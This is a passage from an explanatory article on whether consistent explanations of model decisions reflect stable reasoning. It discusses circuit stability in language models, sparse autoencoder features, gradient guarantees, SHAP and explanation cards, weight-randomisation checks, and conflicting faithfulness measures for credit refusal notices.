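| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did well on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily have concluded that the model used one mechanism for both tasks.

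The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive sentences. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on recalling the eighth. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their individual scores before averaging. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found several families of circuits for the Mary-and-John task. In GPT-2 small, the main division between families depended on the order of the names.

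### When circuits ought to differ

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divides a task into parts and compares their circuits, rather than redrawing prompts at random. Each circuit is a list of importance scores for all the edges, and Spearman's ρ measures how similar two lists are. A model counts as stable if, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers, the average similarity between parts exceeds a chosen threshold.

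Sun divided addition problems for gemma-2-2b into 64 parts by the number of digits in each number. At a threshold of 0.6, the parts fell into about five families. Sums with a longer first number used different circuits from sums with a longer second number, even though the order doesn't affect the answer. The model's accuracy also changed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This is better evidence of unstable reasoning than a difference between circuits alone, because the model's behaviour changed too.

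Sun also gives a case in which circuits should differ. Adding brackets to a logical expression that contains only "not" does not change its value, so a model should be able to use the same circuit with or without them. If the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the value, so it makes sense to use different circuits. The model phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without brackets for both kinds of expression. Adding brackets lowered its performance by 40% on expressions with only "not", but its performance was much more stable on those that also contained "and". A rule that rewards similar circuits would penalise the model equally in both cases, even though using different circuits was a mistake only in the first.

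In a third experiment, Sun split sports questions into five random groups. The groups' circuits became more similar when the models reasoned step by step before answering. But random groups contain similar mixtures of questions, so their averages can agree even if individual questions use different circuits. Sun acknowledges that this experiment in some sense measures the variance of the circuits rather than differences between true subtasks.

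### Stable circuits that are not specific

Circuits can also look misleadingly stable without averaging. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models. They then measured the share of each circuit's components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and MLP blocks.

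The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so their stability within a task is weaker evidence than it seems that the models use the same computation throughout that task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Like the lender's generic reply, these circuits are stable because they apply to almost everything.

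When the components were individual neurons, median reuse fell to 3.9%, but removing a task's own circuit still did far more damage than removing another task's. Low reuse of neurons does not prove that the model reasons differently each time, because different neurons can carry out the same procedure. Sun makes the same point about circuits in general.

The method used to find the circuits again made a large difference. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

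### Features from sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers use sparse autoencoders to find units that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. For example, one feature might be active when a text is about missed payments.

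Researchers can use features to test whether a paraphrase changes the internal explanation. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) checks whether the same feature stays active when the wording changes but the meaning does not, on the grounds that an explanation is hard to reproduce if its feature disappears. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), graphs of the features behind concepts such as toxicity differed in their outer parts across 100 prompts but shared a core.

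The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from two random starting points shared only 30% of their features. The language model was the same both times, so this variation came from the explainer. It resembles rerun noise but appears only when someone retrains the autoencoder, so a study that uses one autoencoder for all its prompts can't detect it.

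Keeping only the features that reappear would make the explanations more consistent, but it could remove information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that stable features were easier to interpret and more often described how words function in context, while unstable ones tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. But some of the less stable features helped reconstruct the model's activations, so they were not just artefacts of training.

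## What further tests show whether low variance reflects stable reasoning?

Steady explanations can prove something about a model if they come with a guarantee. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) shows that we can use a gradient to work out how a model behaves near an input once we also know how fast the gradient can change there. Without such a guarantee, a lender has to rely on weaker checks, each of which catches a different error.

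### Gradients with a stability guarantee

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down which model could have made the prediction. Suppose an applicant knows their own score and knows that the lender's model belongs to some class of functions, such as all linear ones. Some of the functions in the class give the applicant that score, and some of those also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second set has strictly lower Rademacher complexity than the first. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit labels chosen by coin flips. For *n* random inputs *xᵢ* with random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, it is

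R = E[the largest value of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ*g*(*xᵢ*) that any function *g* in the set achieves].

A gradient is informative about a linear model, because the score and the gradient together determine the whole function. A constant explainer is never informative, because it gives every model the same explanation.

If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient isn't informative about other applicants either. We can take any function *g* that gives the applicant the right score, replace it with the lender's model inside a tiny ball around the applicant, and join the two smoothly. The new function has the right gradient but agrees with *g* on every random input outside the ball. The same argument works for functions that stay close to a straight line but may have ripples, like *x* + 0.001 sin(1000*x*). Limiting the length of the gradient doesn't help,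 because the gradient could still change direction abruptly.

Günther and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the gradient, a radius *r* and a rate δ, and require that

‖∇*f*(*y*) − ∇*f*(*z*)‖ ≤ δ‖*y* − *z*‖ for all *y* and *z* within *r* of *x*.

They prove that a gradient with this guarantee is always informative about differentiable functions whose gradients have limited length. Adding up the gradient along the line from *x* to a nearby point *x* + *h* shows that

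|*f*(*x* + *h*) − *f*(*x*) − ∇*f*(*x*)·*h*| ≤ (δ/2)‖*h*‖².

If the gradient at *x* is not zero, every function that matches the explanation must rise in directions close to the gradient, at least for short steps. With positive probability, all the random inputs fall in that region and all their labels are −1. A function that slopes the other way then fits the labels better, but it does not match the explanation. The set of matching functions therefore has lower complexity. If the gradient is zero, the matching functions must be nearly flat close to *x*, and a sloping function fits some labels better.

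Suppose the score's slope with respect to debt is −0.4, with δ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2. Cutting debt by 0.1 must then raise the score by 0.04, give or take 0.0025. If δ were 20, the margin would be 0.1, so the score might fall. The explanation would still count as informative, because cuts smaller than 0.04 would be certain to raise the score. An explanation can therefore easily count as informative, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much it reveals to later work.

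Low variance in a sample of neighbours proves less than a guarantee that covers every point within a given radius. A model can be altered inside a tiny ball around each of any finite number of points, so it can have identical gradients at 20 sampled neighbours and behave quite differently between them. If the neighbours are a random sample and all 20 explanations agree, we can be 95% confident only that no more than about 14% of the neighbourhood disagrees.

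Deriving the guarantee requires access to the model, and for many models no guarantee exists. If a ReLU network's gradient jumps anywhere within the radius, no finite δ satisfies it. The guarantee also covers only how the score responds to nearby inputs, and the postcode model satisfies it with δ = 0.

### Explanation cards

In a follow-up, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that explanation providers attach a plain-language card describing where each explanation holds. One of their cards is for an applicant whom a decision tree refused a loan for lack of savings. The card includes advice to save 100 Deutschmarks and a warning that this will work only if the applicant does not open a checking account. It also describes similar applicants, those under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less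 than 100 Deutschmarks in savings, who are all refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

An applicant can use this claim about consistency because the card shows which applicants the explanation covers. A variance of 0.002 would be of little use to them. Günther and colleagues also prove that such advice is informative if and only if it remains valid throughout some region around either the applicant or the suggested end point.

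They prove a similar result for SHAP. If every SHAP value stays within a small enough tolerance throughout a region that contains some of the data, the values are informative. But SHAP values that look stable can still mislead. In one example, a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease sees a plot of the SHAP values for age, covering a patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rise steadily with age, so the doctor might assume that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But increasing only the patient's age lowers the predicted risk. The SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on age, and the plot doesn't show those changes.

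The card for SHAP shows the change in prediction beside the SHAP values. For each point in the region, the software varies age alone and records how the prediction changes. It then draws the largest and smallest changes as an envelope. If the envelope is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. The points seem to be only the patients in the data. If so, changes for other patients may fall outside the envelope.

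Günther and colleagues also measure how much a feature's SHAP value varies among inputs with the same value of that feature. Unlike ordinary explanation variance, this measure is zero for the SHAP values of 2*a* + *b*, because applicants with the same *a* always get the same SHAP value for *a*, and likewise for *b*. If the measure is at most ε for each of *d* features, a sum of one-feature functions approximates the model in that region with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε. With three features and ε = 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.03. A fixed rule can still fail this test. For example, a model that outputs the larger of income and collateral can fail because no sum of one-feature functions reproduces it.

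### Reference points and randomised weights

A lender that can't prove any guarantee can still report both the change in score and the change in explanation for every pair of applicants. If neither changes much, the model may be smooth. If only the score changes, the explainer's output may not depend on the model, although a linear model's gradient also stays constant while its score changes. If only the explanation changes, as with the bull mastiff picture, the model's slope may have changed or the explainer may be noisy.

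Another test is to compare the explanation variance among similar applicants with the variance across all applicants. Suppose the variance among similar applicants is 0.001. If it is 0.1 across all applicants, similar applicants get much more similar explanations than applicants picked at random. If it is only 0.0011 across all applicants, almost everyone gets the same explanation, and the low variance among similar applicants means very little. Shuffling the explanations among all applicants gives a random baseline with the same overall variance for this comparison.

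If low variance is to count in an explainer's favor, the explainer should at least beat a constant explainer on a test of faithfulness. A constant explainer can happen to be right, such as one that always returns (2, 1) for 2*a* + *b*, but changing the model shows that its explanation doesn't depend on the model. If we replace the model's weights with random ones and get −*a* + 3*b*, the correct gradient becomes (−1, 3), while the constant explainer still returns (2, 1).

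Researchers apply the same test to neural networks by randomising the trained weights. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which found that some methods' explanations do not get much worse when most of what the network has learned is gone. Such explanations can't be a good guide to the network's reasoning, even if they vary little across similar inputs.

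Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A random explainer passes because its output changes on every run, so the change after randomisation has to exceed the variation between reruns on the same model and input. Some sound explainers may also seem to fail. An explainer that multiplies the gradient by the input gives every zero-valued pixel an attribution of zero, whatever the weights, so its maps of a digit on a black background will look somewhat alike before and after randomisation.

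The lender could also run the whole consistency test on the randomised model. If the explanations vary just as little there, the rule the model learned in training can't be the reason for the low variance. A smooth network or an insensitive explainer would be a more likely reason.

### Models with known rules

The most direct check of a consistency score is to apply it to models whose rules the lender wrote. Four of the loan models from earlier sections make a small test set. The table gives their gradient variance for applicants near the point, if any, where the slopes change.

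| | Slopes constant or changing slowly | Slopes changing abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone | 0 (2*a* + *b*) | 0.5 (larger of income and collateral) |
| Rule depends on income | 0.00002 (gradual shift from debt to credit history) | 0.5 (switch at $41,100) |

The variance depends almost entirely on the column, so it measures how abruptly the slopes change and barely indicates whether the rule changes. A lender that tested only 2*a* + *b* and the model with the switch at $41,100 would conclude that the score perfectly separates fixed rules from changing ones, so a useful test set needs all four combinations.

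Training a network on data labelled by a known rule is more realistic than writing the function by hand, but the network may learn a different rule that fits the same data. If debt and missed payments nearly always go together in the data, the network could base its scores on either. To find out which, the lender would have to test it on applicants for whom the two rules give different scores.

For real models with unknown rules, the lender could compare models that are equally smooth. Suppose two models' scores change by the same amount across the same neighbours, but one model's SHAP values vary five times as much. Output smoothness can't explain that difference, so it is worth investigating.

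Matching on curvature would leave nothing to compare, because curvature determines gradient variance for small input changes. It makes more sense to match on the change in output and report curvature separately.

### Adjusting for smoothness

With many models, a lender could adjust for smoothness statistically instead of finding matched pairs. Suppose it trains 100 models and scores each one for consistency, faithfulness and smoothness. The correlations below are invented:

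- consistency and faithfulness: 0.50
- consistency and smoothness: 0.72
- faithfulness and smoothness: 0.60

The correlation of 0.50 seems to show that models with steadier explanations also have more faithful ones. But smoothness on its own would produce a correlation of 0.72 × 0.60, or about 0.43. The partial correlation, which measures how consistency and faithfulness are related after removing the linear effect of smoothness from both, is

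(0.50 − 0.72 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.60²)) = 0.068 / 0.555 ≈ 0.12.

With 100 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.31, so the remaining relationship could easily be zero. The same could well be true for measures like CIES, whose correlation with steady predictions was also 0.72 for random forests.

However, adjusting for smoothness can remove real signal, because applying one simple rule to everyone often makes a model smoother. Suppose stable reasoning makes models smoother, with a correlation of 0.8, and smoothness makes explanations both more consistent and more faithful. If smoothness and consistency correlate at 0.72, stable reasoning and consistency would correlate at 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.58, so consistency would be decent evidence of stable reasoning. Yet the partial correlation between consistency and faithfulness would be zero, because the adjustment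 removes the link through smoothness that makes the score useful.

Adjusting for smoothness can also remove too little of its effect if the measure of smoothness is noisy. In the first example, if 20% of the variance in the smoothness scores were measurement error, correcting for it would change the partial correlation from 0.12 to −0.09. The adjusted figure therefore depends on what causes smoothness and how well the lender measures it, and the lender can't determine either from the correlations alone. Models with known rules are better evidence because the lender decides which models reason stably and how smooth they are.

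### Do predictions and explanations respond to the same features?

Tan proposes a test called Sensitivity Consistency, which compares what moves the prediction with what moves the explanation. It works as follows for an image:

1. Divide the image into segments of about 50 pixels.
2. Generate 5,000 random masks, each of which hides some of the segments.
3. For each masked image, record how much the model's confidence changed, and calculate Spearman's ρ between the new attribution map and the original one.
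4. Give a segment a high *prediction sensitivity* if the confidence tends to hold up when the segment is visible, and a high *explanation sensitivity* if the attribution map does.
5. Calculate Spearman's ρ between the two lists of sensitivities.

A score of 1 means that the same segments matter, in the same order, for the prediction and for the explanation. Tan tested six explainers. On MNIST digits, all except Grad-CAM averaged above 0.6. Scores were much lower on CIFAR-10, where the images are more complex and Tan used a larger network. DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, did best at 0.351. Grad-CAM scored 0.052. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, fell from 0.609 on MNIST to −0.012, no better than random explanations.

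A second version of the test hides groups of the network's weights instead of parts of the image. This tests more directly whether an explanation follows the model's computation. The scores were low even on MNIST, from 0.14 for Grad-CAM to 0.32 for Integrated Gradients, and they fell further on CIFAR-10.

Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of ImageNet pictures. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did relatively well both in the ratings and on Sensitivity Consistency. This comparison is weak support for the test, since it covers only five explainers and the ratings measure plausibility. Grad-CAM's good result is more interesting because it had scored close to random on CIFAR-10. An explainer's good score on one model evidently doesn't carry over to another.

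Sensitivity Consistency is a useful complement to a variance score because it requires explanations to change when something important changes. But it would also penalise the correct gradient of a linear model, and it may score a constant explainer too highly. Tan's algorithm adds up each segment's explanation sensitivity and prediction sensitivity over the same masks. If the attribution map never changes, a segment's explanation sensitivity equals the number of masks that left it visible. That number also raises its prediction sensitivity, so the two totals may correlate across segments even though the explanation is constant. Testing a constant explainer would reveal this, but Tan's random explanations would not if each mask gets a new one. Dividing each total by the number of masks that left the segment visible would remove the problem.

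Hiding parts of an image also produces pictures unlike any in the training data, so the network's response to them may not reflect how it handles normal pictures. Tan acknowledges this limitation, which affects many tests of faithfulness.

### When faithfulness tests disagree

Most of these checks compare consistency with a measure of faithfulness, so the result depends on which measure the lender picks. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which three explanations of the same prediction each do best on a different common measure. One measure is infidelity, applied here to the removal of one feature at a time. The other two use only the features with the highest attributions, in this case the top two. Sufficiency is how far the score falls if we keep only those features, and comprehensiveness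 is how far it falls if we remove them.

The model in the example has four features and gives a score of 20. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

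The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But when the model is given only that explanation's top two features, the score is just 1. The three measures can disagree this much because the features interact.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed this example, so it does not show how often such reversals occur in practice. They do cite experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which measures for heat maps turned out to measure different kinds of fidelity. They attribute this mostly to the measures testing different claims, not to measurement error. An explanation may be meant to predict how the score will change, to name features that are enough to support the decision, or to name features that the decision depends on. Averaging measures that test different claims would not show which explanation is right. The lender has to decide what its explanations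 are meant to claim, and then choose the test.

They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this reference should be close to the borderline for approval, because the notice is meant to explain why the applicant fell short.

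They also describe an applicant for whom Shapley values lead to questionable reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values for the credit history and credit use are 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

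Suppose a second applicant uses just enough less credit that the joint effect disappears. If the lender refuses this applicant too, the notice lists the same two reasons. The notices are perfectly consistent, even though the model's log-odds for the two applicants differ by 4 and neither notice includes the largest reason for the first refusal. Reporting the change in score beside the notices would reveal the problem.

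A faithfulness test that corrects one factor at a time would also expose it. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that this test has the opposite weakness. If a model imposes a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so the test would indicate that neither factor matters.
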